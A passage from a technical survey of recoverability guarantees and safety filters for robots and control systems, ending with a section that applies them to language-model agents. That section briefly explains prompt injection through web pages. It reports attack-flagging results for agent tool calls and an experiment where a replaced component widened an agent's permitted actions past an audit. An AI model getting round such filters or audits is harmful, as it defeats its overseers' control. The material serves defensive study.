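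Bulling and colleagues also suggest *objective ability*, an alternative that takes less computation to check. An agent has this ability if some uniform strategy works from the actual state, even if the agent cannot tell which strategy that is. This condition is reasonable when a designer knows the starting state and can install the right strategy. It is too weak for the inner formula of maintained recoverability, because a robot without "look" in the left room would count as able to return when action 1 merely happens to work there.

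### When belief sets are not enough

A belief set records which states are possible, but not how the agent got there or how likely each state is. In games without chance, the set is enough to decide whether an agent can return with certainty. If chance affects the outcomes and a return with probability 1 is acceptable, the agent may need to remember more than the set.

Suppose the two rooms have locked exits instead of pits. Key 1 fits the left room and key 2 the right, but the locks stick, so even the correct key turns only half the time. When key 1 fails, the robot cannot tell whether the key was wrong or the lock stuck, so its belief set is still {left, right}. A deterministic rule based only on the belief set would try the same key for ever, and the robot would never get out if it were in the other room. A robot that alternates between the keys gets out with probability 1. After 20 attempts,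 the chance that it is still inside is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Alternating takes one extra bit of memory, to record the last key tried. A robot that chooses a key at random each time needs no extra memory, but its chance of still being inside after 20 attempts is higher, at about 0.3 per cent.

*Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) determines when this happens. The table gives the paper's results for reaching a target with probability 1 against an opponent who sees everything.

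| The agent's strategy | Is the belief set enough? | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random, and the agent sees which action it took | Yes | Exponential |
| Random, but the agent does not see which action it took | No | Exponential |
| Deterministic | No | Exponential |

The second case can arise when a separate component makes the random choice and does not report it. It is easy to miss, and Chatterjee and Doyen found that earlier papers had wrongly claimed belief sets were enough in this case. A designer can usually avoid it by having the controller record each action.

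If the opponent's view is also limited, an agent in the second or third case may need memory of *non-elementary* size, which no fixed-height tower of exponentials can bound. Assuming the opponent sees the full state avoids this and is still sound, though it may be too cautious.

These results concern success with probability 1 or with some positive probability. No algorithm can decide in general whether an agent that cannot see the full state can reach its target with probability at least one half, even if there is no opponent.

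Noisy sensors may report the whole state but get parts of it wrong. *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar, 2012) proves that games with such sensors can be translated into ordinary partial-observation games in polynomial time, so the same algorithms apply. However, if any reading is possible in any state, a reading alone can never remove a state from the belief set. The sensor then cannot help guarantee return with certainty, so the designer has to accept a probabilistic guarantee or establish a limit on the sensor's errors.

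### Reducing the cost

An agent that can force a return from a belief set can use the same strategy from any subset of it. A program therefore needs to store only the largest winning sets, which form an *antichain*, a collection in which no set contains another. One stored set of 15 states represents all 32,767 of its non-empty subsets. Chatterjee and Doyen give antichain algorithms for their stochastic games that avoid building the whole exponential game explicitly. The worst case is still exponential because an antichain can itself be very large.

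Another approach is to limit what the controller remembers. In the simplest *observation-based abstraction*, all states that look alike become one abstract state, and the environment may choose any real state within it at every step. The abstract game has at most one state per observation. The abstraction is sound because it only takes information away from the agent, but it makes the robot forget the sign at the door. If each abstract state also includes the previous observation, the robot can still use the sign one step later. A designer can add more past observations until the winning region is large enough.

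A well-chosen counter may help a controller more than a long window of past observations. Suppose the docking robot is two cells from the dock with 4 units of charge and cannot observe how many cancellations its opponent has left. Two of its outward moves may have failed, so the opponent has no cancellations left and the robot can safely drive out one more cell. Or it may have gone out three cells and come back one, so the opponent still has both cancellations and the robot must go no further. Distance and charge are the same in both cases. A controller that counts failed moves can distinguish them, but one without a counter must assume the opponent has both cancellations left, which reduces the robot's range.

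For continuous systems, a guaranteed bound on measurement error can replace belief sets of arbitrary shape. Consider the scalar example x' = x + u + d, with inputs up to 1, disturbances up to 0.4 and home at [−0.5, 0.5]. If each reading of x is wrong by at most ρ and the agent has no other way to tell that it is home, it can be certain of its return only if its final step ends at home from every position consistent with its reading and under every disturbance. This requires 2ρ + 0.8 ≤ 1, so ρ can be at most 0.1. At ρ = 0.15, the environment can keep choosing readings that leave the agent unsure whether it is home. With a dock sensor, the agent could still force a return at this error level. From a reading near home, one step puts it within 0.55 of zero. If the sensor shows that it has missed, the agent can tell from the next reading which side it is on and get home with a second step.

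The range of readings from which a controller can guarantee a return also depends on how it uses them. At ρ = 0.1, a controller that discards old readings and plans for the worst next one gains only 0.4 per step, and can guarantee a return within five steps from readings up to 2.6. A controller that keeps only the positions consistent with both its prediction and its latest reading gains the full 0.6 per step, because it needs a precise position only for the last move. It can guarantee a return within the same five steps from readings up to 3.4.

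### A game over the estimate and its uncertainty

Most estimators do not guarantee a limit on the error. A *Kalman filter* gives a best estimate and a *covariance* matrix Σ, which describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. An ordinary safety controller that treats the estimate as the true state can fail because the true state may already be unsafe when the controller reacts, and because the error changes as new measurements arrive.

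*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes the estimator in the game. The game state consists of the variables the agent knows exactly, its estimate of the others, and Σ. The agent knows this whole state because its filter computes the estimate and Σ. The filter also predicts each measurement, and the difference between the actual and predicted measurements is the *innovation* e. The filter corrects the estimate in proportion to e, and the correction is larger when the estimate is more uncertain.

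The opponent in this game chooses both the physical disturbance and the innovation. Since random innovations have no upper limit, Paudel and Borquez restrict each component to

|eᵢ| ≤ κ√Sᵢᵢ, with S = CΣCᵀ + R,

where C relates the state to the measurements and R describes the measurement noise. The opponent can thus shift each measurement by up to κ standard deviations, always in the most harmful direction. The failure set also grows by κ√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the position part of Σ. This margin is κ standard deviations in the direction where the position is least certain.

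The covariance Σ follows a known equation that does not depend on the measured values, although it can depend on where the agent goes, so the solution can account for how the uncertainty will change along a route. The game needs only the avoidance part of the reach-avoid equation, and existing solvers can handle it. But Σ adds many dimensions (six entries for three estimated variables), so Paudel and Borquez use the neural solver DeepReach.

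They prove that if the solution marks the current estimate and covariance as safe, the true position is outside the failure set at that instant with a minimum probability. For a position in two dimensions, this probability is

1 − e^(−κ²/2),

or about 86.5 per cent for κ = 2 and 98.9 per cent for κ = 3. The proof assumes that the position error is Gaussian and that Σ does not understate it.

### The quadrotor test

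The main test simulates a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Its speed and tilt are known but its position is only estimated, so the game has nine variables. A simple controller steers it through worst-case wind towards a goal beyond an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. A safety filter may override this controller near the obstacle. Paudel and Borquez ran 2,000 simulations for each setting, with the same starting states and noise for every filter.

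The paper compares its filter with four others. The plain filter treats the estimate as the true position. Two others add a constant margin to the plain filter, one based on the steady level of uncertainty and the other on the largest level in the training range. The fourth applies a control barrier function to the estimate and covariance. The last column shows how much each filter changed the controller's commands over a run.

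| Filter | κ | Runs with a collision | Mean clearance | Total intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | −0.44 m | 0 |
| Plain | – | 70.8% | −0.08 m | 3.47 |
| Steady-level margin | 2 | 4.2% | 0.27 m | 3.38 |
| Steady-level margin | 3 | 0.2% | 0.43 m | 3.39 |
| Largest margin | 2 | 0% | 0.52 m | 3.47 |
| Largest margin | 3 | 0% | 0.79 m | 3.61 |
| Barrier function | 2 | 16.7% | 0.13 m | 7.77 |
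| Barrier function | 3 | 2.5% | 0.28 m | 7.98 |
| Estimation-aware | 2 | 1.55% | 0.32 m | 3.03 |
| Estimation-aware | 3 | 0% | 0.49 m | 2.93 |

The plain filter, which ignores the estimation error, prevented fewer than a third of the collisions. On average, it first acted 0.78 metres from the obstacle's centre, compared with 1.41 metres for the estimation-aware filter at κ = 3.

The estimation-aware filter has a much smaller advantage over a constant margin. With κ = 2, the largest constant margin also prevented every collision and kept almost the same distance as the estimation-aware filter with κ = 3, though the estimation-aware filter intervened about 16 per cent less. The constant margin did so well partly because the uncertainty in this test started at its steady level and did not depend on the vehicle's motion. The uncertainty therefore never changed, so the estimation-aware filter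 had no changes to adapt to.

In a second test, a simulated car drove away from a radio beacon whose signal became noisier with distance. The car collided in 61.3 per cent of 2,000 runs with the plain filter, and in none with the largest constant margin or the estimation-aware filter. The estimation-aware filter was active in 29 per cent of the time steps, against 49 per cent for the largest margin, and intervened 36 per cent less. The smaller constant margin intervened less still, and the car collided in only 0.15 per cent of runs. That rate is too close to zero for 2,000 runs to establish a difference in safety.

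### Caution in the pursuit test

The new filter prevented far more collisions than the constant margins did when the opponent was a pursuing vehicle. Paudel and Borquez ran 7,500 simulations for each filter at each of three levels of initial uncertainty.

| Filter | Runs with a collision, from lowest to highest initial uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4%, 28.0%, 25.4% |
| Plain | 30.4%, 26.9%, 24.3% |
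| Largest constant margin | 7.2%, 5.0%, 4.1% |
| Estimation-aware | 2.5%, 0.3%, 0.1% |

This safety required a lot of caution. In cross-sections of the state space, the unsafe set was on average 13.6 times larger than the plain one at the lowest uncertainty and 37 times larger at the highest. The filter intervened in 91 to 100 per cent of runs, although at most 31.4 per cent would have ended in a collision without it. Paudel and Borquez attribute this to the deliberately large sensor noise and to an opponent that can choose the worst innovation at every instant. In practice, innovations vary at random and partly cancel out.

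Despite this caution, the computed set is not reliably conservative. On a part of the problem small enough to solve on a grid, the neural network marked about 4 to 8.5 per cent of the unsafe set as safe. The theorem about κ does not cover these errors, so the learned value function needs its own certificate.

### From an instant to a whole run

The theorem also covers only one instant at a time. At κ = 3, the probability of failure at any instant is at most 1.1 per cent, so adding these bounds gives no guarantee after about 90 instants. This sum is pessimistic because errors at neighbouring instants are closely related, and the low collision rates suggest that the true risk is much smaller. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent safety over 100 chosen instants by addition would require κ ≈ 4.8, which makes the margin 60 per cent wider and still does not cover the time between those instants.

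The Gaussian assumption is reasonable for ordinary sensor noise but not for an opponent who can tamper with the measurements. A false positioning signal can move the estimate steadily in one direction while the filter's covariance stays small. For such an attack, the designer needs a limit on what the attacker can do to the sensors as well as the limit on physical disturbances.

All three tests concern avoiding failure rather than returning home. Paudel and Borquez note that the same margin applies in reverse for a target, so the home set shrinks by κ√λ. With the quadrotor's steady uncertainty and κ = 3, the margin is about 0.46 metres, and a circular landing area with a smaller radius would disappear. The agent would first have to reduce its uncertainty, for example by flying past a beacon. Since the covariance is part of the game state, a solver can in principle find such a detour, as the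 two-room solver finds "look".

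## Running and testing a recovery controller

A recovery strategy brings an agent home but doesn't perform its task, such as inspecting roofs or delivering pallets. Most machines therefore run it alongside an ordinary controller, which may be a planner, a human operator or an unverified neural network. A *safety filter* between the ordinary controller and the motors lets that controller act, but overrides it before the agent loses the ability to return. The guarantee of return then depends on the filter and its model, not on the quality of the ordinary controller.

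### The least-restrictive rule

At each step, the filter does the following:

1. Take the action that the ordinary controller proposes.
2. Find every state that could come next, for every move the environment may make.
3. If all these states lie in the winning region, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the recovery strategy's move.

The filter should use the region for maintained recoverability. It then allows the same moves as the maximally permissive controller. For example, the docking robot may drive out only if its slack is at least 2.

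This rule keeps a return possible but does not make the system return. If there is a fixed deadline, the filter can check whether each state is in the region from which the system can still return in the time left. That region shrinks as the deadline approaches, until the filter allows only moves towards home. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that any controller under such a filter reaches its target in time if the value function is exact and smooth and the filter acts continuously.

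When a recall may come at any moment, the filter tests each state against the full time limit and starts the countdown only when the recall comes. If the countdown restarted at every later step, the agent could postpone its arrival indefinitely.

### Sampling and delay

In continuous time, the filter passes every action while V < 0 and applies the recovery strategy when V reaches 0. A real filter checks the state only at intervals, so it always acts slightly late. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a rocket that had to reach a landing area within one second. Even with time steps of half a millisecond, the rocket ended just outside the area. They attribute the miss to the delay in switching.

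In the braking example, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s needs 4 metres to stop with a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s². The vehicle may travel farther and speed up before the filter's next check, so the margin must account for both.

| When the filter can act | Proposed action | Distance needed now |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | any | 4.00 m |
| Every 0.1 s | coast | 4.41 m |
| Every 0.1 s | accelerate fully | 4.83 m |
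| Every 0.1 s, and the brakes respond 0.1 s late | accelerate fully | 5.72 m |

A filter that checks only the current state must keep a margin large enough for the worst possible action, while one that predicts the effect of the proposed action can let the vehicle coast closer to the wall.

When observations arrive late, the filter must also account for commands it has already approved. Suppose the docking robot's observations arrive three steps late. The latest observation shows a full battery at the dock and a slack of 6, but three outward moves are already under way. A filter that ignores them would approve a fourth, after which two cancellations would strand the robot. The correct rule subtracts 2 from the slack for each outward move already under way.

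In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) include this queue in the game. Listing every state with every possible queue makes the game grow exponentially with the delay, so they first solve the game without delay, discard the losing states, and then increase the delay one step at a time. Discarding these states is sound because a state that is losing with a short delay is also losing with a longer one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the method to controllers whose memory is shorter than the delay.

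They tested their filters, which they call *shields*, in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, a car approached a crosswalk, and pedestrians could move a metre in any direction every half second. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds with no observation delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. Longer delays made the shield brake earlier, because the pedestrian could have moved further since the last observation. The shields prevented every collision in the tests, helped by a model that overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking.

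### Chattering

A recovery controller that minimises V usually applies full force in one direction or another. At the edge of the winning region, the ordinary controller may push the agent outwards and the recovery controller may push it back, many times a second. This *chattering* wastes energy and wears out motors.

A gentler filter chooses the input closest to the proposed one that still prevents V from rising above zero. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues go further and limit how fast the agent may approach the edge, by requiring

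dV/dt ≤ −γV

under the worst disturbance. With γ = 0.5 per second, V may rise by at most 2 per second when it is −4, but only by 0.5 per second when it is −1. A small γ makes the filter behave much like the recovery controller, and a large one delays intervention until the last moment. In the rocket example, the total cost of control effort and distance from the target was lowest near γ = 1.

A simpler remedy is to use separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back. If the braking filter takes over when the vehicle has 0.9 metres to spare, it might wait until the vehicle has 2 metres before releasing the brakes. A gap between the thresholds is more useful when there is delay. In the CARLA tests, shields with longer delays switched on and off more often because they prepared for movements that the other car then did not make.

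### Filtering switches between modes

In a hybrid system, the ordinary controller proposes both a mode switch and a continuous input. The filter in Borquez and colleagues' hybrid-systems paper checks the switch first. If the switch leads to a losing state, the filter replaces it with the switch that has the best value, which may mean staying in the current mode. It then checks the continuous input in the resulting mode.

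The order matters because the same input can be safe in one mode and unsafe in another. At 2 m/s and 3 metres from the wall, the braking vehicle can stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. A filter that approved gentle acceleration for the dry road and then allowed a turn onto a wet one would have approved an unsafe input.

Borquez and colleagues prove that, if the system starts in the safe region, the filter keeps it there whatever the ordinary controller proposes. The proof assumes that the value function is exact and that the filter controls the switches, since the filter cannot veto a switch that the environment chooses.

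The tests paired the filter with two deliberately poor controllers on a simulated jumping robot. One pushed the robot straight along the ground into obstacles, and the other made hops that were too low to clear them. In both cases, the filter produced a higher jump just in time. It intervened earlier before the second obstacle, because the robot was still coming down from its first jump and needed more room. Each query took about 0.16 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor. On the spacecraft model, the ordinary controller did nothing, and the filter fired the thrusters early enough to avoid collisions. Each query there took 0.19 milliseconds.

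These tests concern avoiding failure. Borquez and colleagues note that the same construction works for a reach-avoid region, which a filter would use if it had to keep a return possible.

### Planning so that a return stays possible

A filter that intervenes only at the boundary of the recoverable states can ruin a plan made without considering that boundary. *SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the recovery requirement into the planner. From every state along the planned path, the robot must be able to reach a recovery target within a time limit without entering a forbidden state.

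The planner simulates many random variations of a plan and averages the good ones. An earlier method, Contingency-MPPI, ran a second random search inside the first to look for an escape route from each planned state. A failed search did not rule out a route, because the samples might have missed it. SCRAMPPI instead looks up a reach-avoid value function and accepts a state only if the value is below zero by a chosen margin.

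The planner also checks the averaged command before executing it, because one good plan may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, while their average hits it. If the averaged command fails, the planner tries the first command of the lowest-cost acceptable plan. If that fails too, it reports a failure. The robot then starts its recovery only if the designer has made such a report one of the triggers, a step that is easy to forget.

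Srirangam and colleagues compared four planners in simulation. In 100 cluttered maps, a robot discovered obstacles and recovery targets as it drove and had to keep a target within 1.4 seconds' reach. On 25 icy bends, a car that lost grip had to reach the roadside within 2.6 seconds before continuing. None of the planners knew where the ice was, and SCRAMPPI computed its recoverable region as if ice covered the whole road.

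| Planner | Maps completed | Mean time to goal on the maps | Icy bends completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery requirement | 88 of 100 | 16.0 s | 3 of 25 |
| Contingency-MPPI | 97 of 100 | 22.4 s | 20 of 25 |
| Joint optimisation of plan and escape | 84 of 100 | 23.1 s | 18 of 25 |
| SCRAMPPI | 100 of 100 | 20.4 s | 25 of 25 |

On the maps, the difference between 97 and 100 successes could be chance. The difference in speed is clearer. SCRAMPPI took about 50 milliseconds per planning cycle on average, compared with 165 for Contingency-MPPI. SCRAMPPI also entered no states from which recovery was impossible, but the test identified those states using the same value function SCRAMPPI had used for planning, so it is partly circular.

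A wheeled robot then had to cross a room while staying within 1.6 seconds of a place hidden from a simulated observer. It reached its goal in all 20 trials without an alarm, and it reached a hiding place in time in all 20 trials with an alarm. With only 20 trials of each kind, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on each failure rate is still about 14 per cent. The observer's position was fixed and known, and the simulations assumed no disturbance. The results therefore support the planning method more than its robustness against an opponent.

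### Proving that a fixed controller recovers

Many machines already have a backup controller, and the task is to prove that it works. In a *runtime assurance* architecture, a monitor measures the level of risk at regular intervals and switches from the ordinary controller to the backup when the risk rises. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) uses four levels called bad, unsafe, safe and safer. Despite its name, "safe" is the level at which the backup takes over. "Safer" corresponds to the home set and "bad" to the failure set.

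A system is recoverable in their sense if two conditions hold in every run that starts at the safe level or better:

- The system never enters a bad state, even between two measurements.
- Whenever it is at the safe level, it is at the safer level or better exactly t measurements later.

Runs can be infinitely long, but Nigam and Talcott prove that checking a single recovery period is enough if two conditions hold. The monitor must measure often enough to notice danger between samples, and the system must not be able to jump past the safe level without triggering the backup. Their program searches symbolically for a counterexample among all the speeds, distances and accelerations that a scenario allows. If none exists, the property holds for the whole scenario.

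In the first scenario, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its level is safer if the distance it has beyond its stopping distance is at least three seconds' travel at its current speed, safe if it is at least two seconds' and unsafe if it is at least one. With measurements every 0.1 seconds, the first attempt to prove recovery failed because of a counterexample in which the vehicle was moving very slowly half a metre from the crossing, where all the levels almost coincide. Nigam and Talcott then also counted very slow and very distant vehicles as safer, and the program proved recovery in five measurements but not in four.

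Calculations for full braking agree with the program's results. A vehicle at 10 m/s at the lower edge of the safe level has 20 metres beyond its stopping distance, and full braking preserves those 20 metres while the speed falls. If the safer level requires three seconds' travel beyond the stopping distance, the vehicle reaches it when its speed falls to 6.7 m/s, after 0.42 seconds. If the level requires five seconds' travel, the speed must fall to 4 m/s, which takes 0.75 seconds, so the program found a counterexample for five measurements in that case. A wide gap between the levels prevents chattering but makes recovery take longer.

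The proof survived sensor errors of 10 and 12.5 per cent of the distance to the pedestrian, but not 33 or 50 per cent.

In the second scenario, the vehicle follows another on a highway. With risk levels based on a standard formula for safe following distance, the program proved recovery in two measurements if the leader brakes at no more than 2 m/s². When the leader could brake at 5 m/s², the ordinary backup failed, but one that always applied full braking passed. The check that measurements are frequent enough did not finish within an hour for that case, so recovery was not fully proved.

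### An acceptance procedure

A proof applies only to the model, so an engineer still has to test the machine. Each step of the following procedure is meant to find different kinds of error, and the tests should run on the complete software, including the ordinary controller, the filter and all delays.

1. **Replay the computed worst-case opponent.** The solver that finds the agent's best input also finds the disturbance that raises V fastest. Start from states near the edge of the winning region, let the recovery controller act, and apply that disturbance. V should not rise by more than the numerical tolerance. In a finite game, the rank should fall at every step until the agent is home. A violation here points to a programming or numerical error, because the opponent has stayed within its assumed powers.
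2. **Search for stronger opponents.** The computed opponent is the worst one for the model, but the software may have weaknesses that the model lacks, such as a disturbance timed to fall between two checks. Train an opposing policy or search over disturbance sequences in a detailed simulator. If the opponent wins within the assumed bound, the system fails the test. If it wins only beyond the bound, the result shows how much margin there is.
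3. **Perturb the model.** Change the mass, friction, delay and sensor error, first separately and then together, until the agent fails to return. Compare each breaking point with the range expected in service.
4. **Log disturbances against their bound.** After each step, subtract the change that the model predicts without a disturbance from the change that the sensors show. In the scalar example, this gives d = x' − x − u. If each reading may be wrong by 0.1, a true disturbance of 0.4 can look like 0.6, so only a larger value proves that the bound of 0.4 is wrong. Repeated values between 0.4 and 0.6 are still a reason to investigate.
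5. **Confirm that the agent does useful work.** Record completed tasks, time taken and the share of time for which the filter is in control, and compare them with runs without the filter. Include runs with and without a recall, as Srirangam and colleagues did.

The last step identifies systems that are safe because they do very little. It can also distinguish between controllers that get the same result on safety tests. In the quadruped experiments, two leg controllers completed a run of the obstacle course without a collision, but one took 58.6 seconds and the other took 17.9.

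For accidental disturbances, 299 independent runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This applies only if the test conditions resemble those in service, and an intelligent opponent can create conditions that do not.

### When the guarantee fails in service

Several failures look the same from outside, because the agent simply does not get home. The logs can distinguish them.

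| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance exceeds its bound | Occasional large prediction errors, often in identifiable conditions such as high wind | Start the return while it is still possible; then raise the bound and solve again, or forbid operation in those conditions |
| Wrong model | Prediction errors that persist in one direction or depend on the input, for example when brakes are worn | Switch to a region computed for the weaker system; then repair the machine or correct the model |
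| Numerical error | V rises although the disturbance is within its bound, or no approved move exists in a state marked as winning | Apply a preset fallback; then refine the computation or require a larger margin |
| Stale estimate | Old timestamps, or a jump in the estimated state when a new reading arrives | Enlarge the set of possible states with the age of the reading; start the return before the set reaches the edge of the region |
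| Home set no longer safe | The agent arrives, or could arrive, at a dock that is blocked or damaged | Remove that state from the home set and use a region computed for the remaining ones |

The need for a fallback for numerical error arose in the pedestrian tests, where the shield occasionally reached states for which it had no approved action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to the coarse model. No accident followed, but a designer should decide in advance what the machine does in such a state. Stopping is often a poor choice for an aircraft or for a robot in a doorway. An earlier version of the quadruped's planner modeled the robot as frozen once it entered an obstacle region, so the planner could not lead it out. The later reach-avoid version removed this restriction.

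According to Srirangam and colleagues, a robot can keep using its old solution while it computes a new one if the failure set only shrinks and the home set only grows, because every old escape route remains valid. Their planner therefore treats unexplored space as occupied until the sensors confirm that it is free. The rule does not apply when a new obstacle appears or a dock closes, and there may be no time to compute a new solution. For the icy road, the computation took 9.7 seconds, almost four times the time limit for the whole recovery.

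A designer who expects to lose a dock can compute a separate winning region for each dock. The filter then keeps the agent in states from which it can force a return to either one. The program must apply the removal procedure for maintained recoverability to the states the two regions share, because the agent may have no move from some of them that keeps it in both regions.

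## Applying the method to language-model agents

In a *language-model agent*, a language model writes text that other software turns into tool calls, such as saving a file or sending an email. A safety filter can supervise such an agent as it would any other controller, but the game is harder to define because no table of states and transitions exists for an office network or a website.

### What the parts of the game become

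| Part of the game | Counterpart for an agent that works on shared files |
|---|---|
| State | File contents, saved versions, access rights, sent messages, unfinished tool calls |
| Home set | States without the agent's unwanted changes and with everyone else's work intact |
| Failure set | States in which somebody's work is lost or confidential text has leaked |
| Agent's moves | Tool calls with their arguments |
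| Environment | Colleagues, other agents, the services behind the tools, and anyone who writes text the agent reads |
| Observations | The text that tools return |

Resetting an agent to an earlier point in its conversation does not restore the full state, because files and sent messages stay unchanged. Many differently worded messages can have the same effect, so the designer should define moves by their effects.

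Part of the state is usually hidden from the agent. If a tool call times out, the agent's belief set contains a state in which the call took effect and one in which it did not. Repeating "add this paragraph at the end" could then add the paragraph twice. Repeating "set paragraph 3 to this text" is harmless in both states, as long as nobody else has changed that paragraph. The agent can also read the file first to find out which state it is in, like using "look" in the two-room example.

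The environment can also act through text. A web page may contain instructions that the language model follows, an attack known as *prompt injection*. A filter can still block the resulting actions, provided its recovery strategy is not a language model that reads the same page. If the strategy is such a model, it has to work for every text an opponent could write.

### A report that a colleague is also editing

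Suppose an agent rewrites a paragraph in a shared report, on a service that keeps no old versions. A colleague may save changes between any two of the agent's actions. The agent has recovered if its rewrite is gone and the colleague's changes are intact, or if the colleague has approved the rewrite.

If the agent saved the old text, it can remove only its own change with a *three-way merge*, which compares the old text, the agent's version and the current file. This works if the colleague has since edited a different paragraph. If the colleague has changed the same line, a person has to decide which words to keep.

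The table shows whether the agent can still force a return after each action, with and without a lock that stops the colleague from editing the agent's paragraph.

| Agent's action | Without a lock | With a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a private copy | Yes | Yes |
| Save the old text, then rewrite the shared paragraph | No: the colleague can change the same line next | Yes |
| Rewrite the paragraph without saving the old text | No | No |
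| Restore the whole file from an old copy | No: this may erase the colleague's work | No: same reason |
| Send the unapproved rewrite to a client | No | No |

Without a lock, the agent leaves the winning region as soon as it rewrites the shared paragraph, even if it has saved the old text. It can still recover if the colleague works elsewhere or helps resolve a conflict.

The lock guarantees a return only if the service merges and saves in one step. Otherwise the colleague could save a change after the agent reads the file but before it writes. A conditional save, which fails if the file has changed since the agent read it, protects the colleague's work. But a colleague who saves often enough can make the save fail every time, so guaranteeing a return requires a fairness assumption. The lock may also expire. If it lasts ten minutes and a merge takes up to two, the agent must start its return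 within eight minutes of acquiring the lock.

### Declaring that an action can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five *reversibility classes*. The last column of the table gives each class's closest counterpart in the game.

| Class | Criterion | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | The agent stays where it is |
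| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a complete record of the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | A path home that needs nobody's help |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | The same, with a larger home set and a cost limit |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | A return that needs another party in the agent's group |
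| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information or destroys something for good | No path home |

By default, their software requests approval for calls rated R2 to R4 and treats unknown calls as R4. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. It labels 62 per cent of the tools R0 and 21 per cent R4. These labels are drafts, and when one author reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter.

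The class of a call can depend on what the agent did earlier. Under one of their rules, once the agent has read data, any call that can send data out is raised to R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this rule flagged the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks for which they could identify one, while a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing flagged 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, it required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 with the simpler rule. The whole improvement came from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data.

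Waghmare and Sufi also tested three ways to undo an agent's file edit. Each result was the same for all four text formats they tried.

| After the agent's edit, somebody | Restore the old file | Restore it only if nothing has changed | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| edits another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
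| edits the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Leaving the file alone protects the later work, but the agent's edit remains, so this is only the "home or safe forever" requirement.

Other tests showed similar problems in declared undo procedures. The registry labels a Git commit R1 because a documented command reverses it. After a contributor added a later commit, that command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed.

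A declared undo procedure usually specifies one action for conditions its author had in mind, whereas a winning strategy specifies an action for every state the environment can produce. The strategy also restricts what the agent does before anything goes wrong. In the shared report, the undo procedure is "write back the old text", while the strategy includes locking the paragraph before editing it. The proof covers every sequence of saves that the model allows. Waghmare and Sufi tested only writers who took turns, so their tests don't show what happens when writers save simultaneously.

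### Deciding where to resume

An interrupted agent may have several saved states to choose from. Suppose version A of a document passed its checks, a later version B failed them, and then a tool call fails. A system that always restores the newest version will resume from B. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) propose that the software running the agent should choose a saved state that current evidence supports, together with an action permitted from that state. If no such pair exists, the software should not continue automatically. For example, A may still be valid, but an unresolved change to an outside system may make a retry unacceptable.

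They compared two ways of choosing a version in 20 pairs of runs with real files. Choosing the newest version restored the rejected one every time, while their rule always selected the approved one. A language model then repaired the document successfully in all 40 runs, so a test of the final document would not have revealed the wrong starting point.

A separate experiment measured how much work an agent had to repeat. When a task failed at its eighth step, starting over took 16 action attempts in total, while restoring an approved checkpoint took nine. Restoring the newest checkpoint did equally well here because that checkpoint was also approved.

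Zhang and Liu also tested whether execution obeyed the decision. In 36 runs, the system continued in the 12 where its rules required it to and refused in the other 24. They then replaced a component with one that expanded the list of permitted actions, and a forbidden action took place. An audit that took the rules from the replacement component accepted the run. An audit that used a copy saved beforehand rejected it, although this did not undo the action. Auditors of a recovery system should therefore get the rules from a source that the system cannot change.

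The experiments use rules that Zhang and Liu supply, so the perfect scores show only that the software follows those rules. The method does not establish that the agent can force a return from the chosen state. A game solver could provide that guarantee by supplying the rule for which actions to permit, and the runtime would enforce each decision and record the evidence for it.

### Learning a recovery policy from text

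If an engineer cannot list the transitions but has a simulator, a program can use it to learn which states are recoverable. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to *guardrails*, the filters that check a language model's inputs or outputs. Most guardrails only block unacceptable outputs, which does not help if a car the model is driving is already heading for an obstacle. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a recovery action.

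ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. It reads a text description z of the situation and estimates a value Q(z, a) for each action a. A positive value means that the agent can take the action and still reach its target without failing. The earlier value functions use the opposite sign convention. The Q-value of a proposed action serves as the monitor, and the recovery policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

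Let h be at least zero in the target set and m be at least zero outside the failure set. For tasks with a target, training moves Q towards

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) min{h, m} + γ min{ m, max{ h, max over a' of Q(z', a') } },

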